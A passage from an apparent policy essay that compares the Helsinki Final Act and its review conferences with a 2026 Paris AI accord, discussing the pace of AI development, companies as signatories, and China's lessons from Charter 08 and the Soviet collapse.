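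#### Speed

The largest improvements in Soviet conduct came more than a decade after the signing, and AI is developing too quickly for diplomacy to take that long. In May 2026 Singer wrote that Chinese models would probably soon match the American ones that had uncovered long-hidden software flaws. By November Bessent was describing "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Burnham warned the same month that development might be nearing the point where AI improves itself with little or no human direction.

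Some of the slowness of Helsinki was useful. Western delegates obtained better terms by letting Brezhnev grow impatient, and the dissidents needed time to find one another. AI negotiators who believe they have only a year or two cannot wait for an opponent to tire, or count on a leader like Gorbachev coming to power a decade later and honouring what a predecessor signed without meaning it. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new arms-control initiative whose organisers draw a related conclusion. They want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology before present choices become hard to undo.

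The speed of AI development is a reason to keep the agenda narrow in the short run, because every added subject takes time to negotiate. It also strengthens the case for frequent reviews. Meetings every two or three years were enough to keep Soviet prisoners in the news, but several generations of AI models would be released between them.

#### Companies as parties

Only states signed the Final Act. In Paris, companies signed alongside states, which was necessary because the companies hold the models and most of the expertise. Singer wants American officials to work closely with developers while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

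A company's signature is weaker than a state's in some respects, because the company's owners can replace the managers who signed and its home government can overrule it. The American signatories in Paris remain subject to a government that rejects global rules. But companies are in some ways easier to hold to their word than the Soviet government was, because their customers, investors and employees can leave, and they operate in countries with courts and a free press. Campaigners who want to use the Helsinki groups' method might do better to start with the nine companies than with a superpower. They could compare each promise in the Paris text with what the companies have published and send the results to the nine governments.

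Such a campaign would not reach the companies that did not sign, and it might discourage others from signing. Soviet leaders did not have the option of not signing, because a European conference without the Soviet Union would have been pointless.

#### What Chinese leaders have learned

Xi's advisers can point to several communist governments that lost power after signing a human-rights clause, whereas Brezhnev's had no such example. In a December 2012 speech, known through leaked accounts, Xi asked why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed, and blamed wavering ideals and the party's loss of control over the army. The following year the Chinese party leadership warned officials in an internal paper, known as Document No. 9, against people who promoted "universal values", civil society and Western ideas of journalism. Chinese leaders would have reason to avoid a text like the Final Act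 if they thought it had helped the Soviet government's critics, even if they did not think it had brought down the Soviet Union.

In December 2008 several hundred Chinese citizens published Charter 08, which they modelled on Charter 77. Like the Czechoslovak signatories, they cited promises their government had already made, including the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified. The police detained Liu Xiaobo, one of the main drafters, two days before publication, and a court later sentenced him to eleven years in prison. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017.

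Liu's case supports the view that a signature achieves little by itself. The signatories of Charter 08 had a text and foreign sympathisers, but no conference at which China had to answer for its conduct every few years, and foreign governments increasingly depended on Chinese trade. Their defeat shows that Beijing knows the Helsinki method well. It does not show that the method would have failed in China with regular reviews and less foreign dependence on Chinese trade, since nobody has tried it there. Chinese negotiators will probably accept general language about people and human control, as they did at Bletchley, and resist a fixed date for reviewing each government's record or any clause that an individual could quote in a complaint.

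The United States is also unlikely to champion such clauses at present, because Trump opposes global rules. A future Congress or president might take a different view, as Congress did in 1976 and Carter in 1977. They would find it easier to act if Britain, Canada and the other Paris signatories had already agreed on a text and a date for reviewing it.
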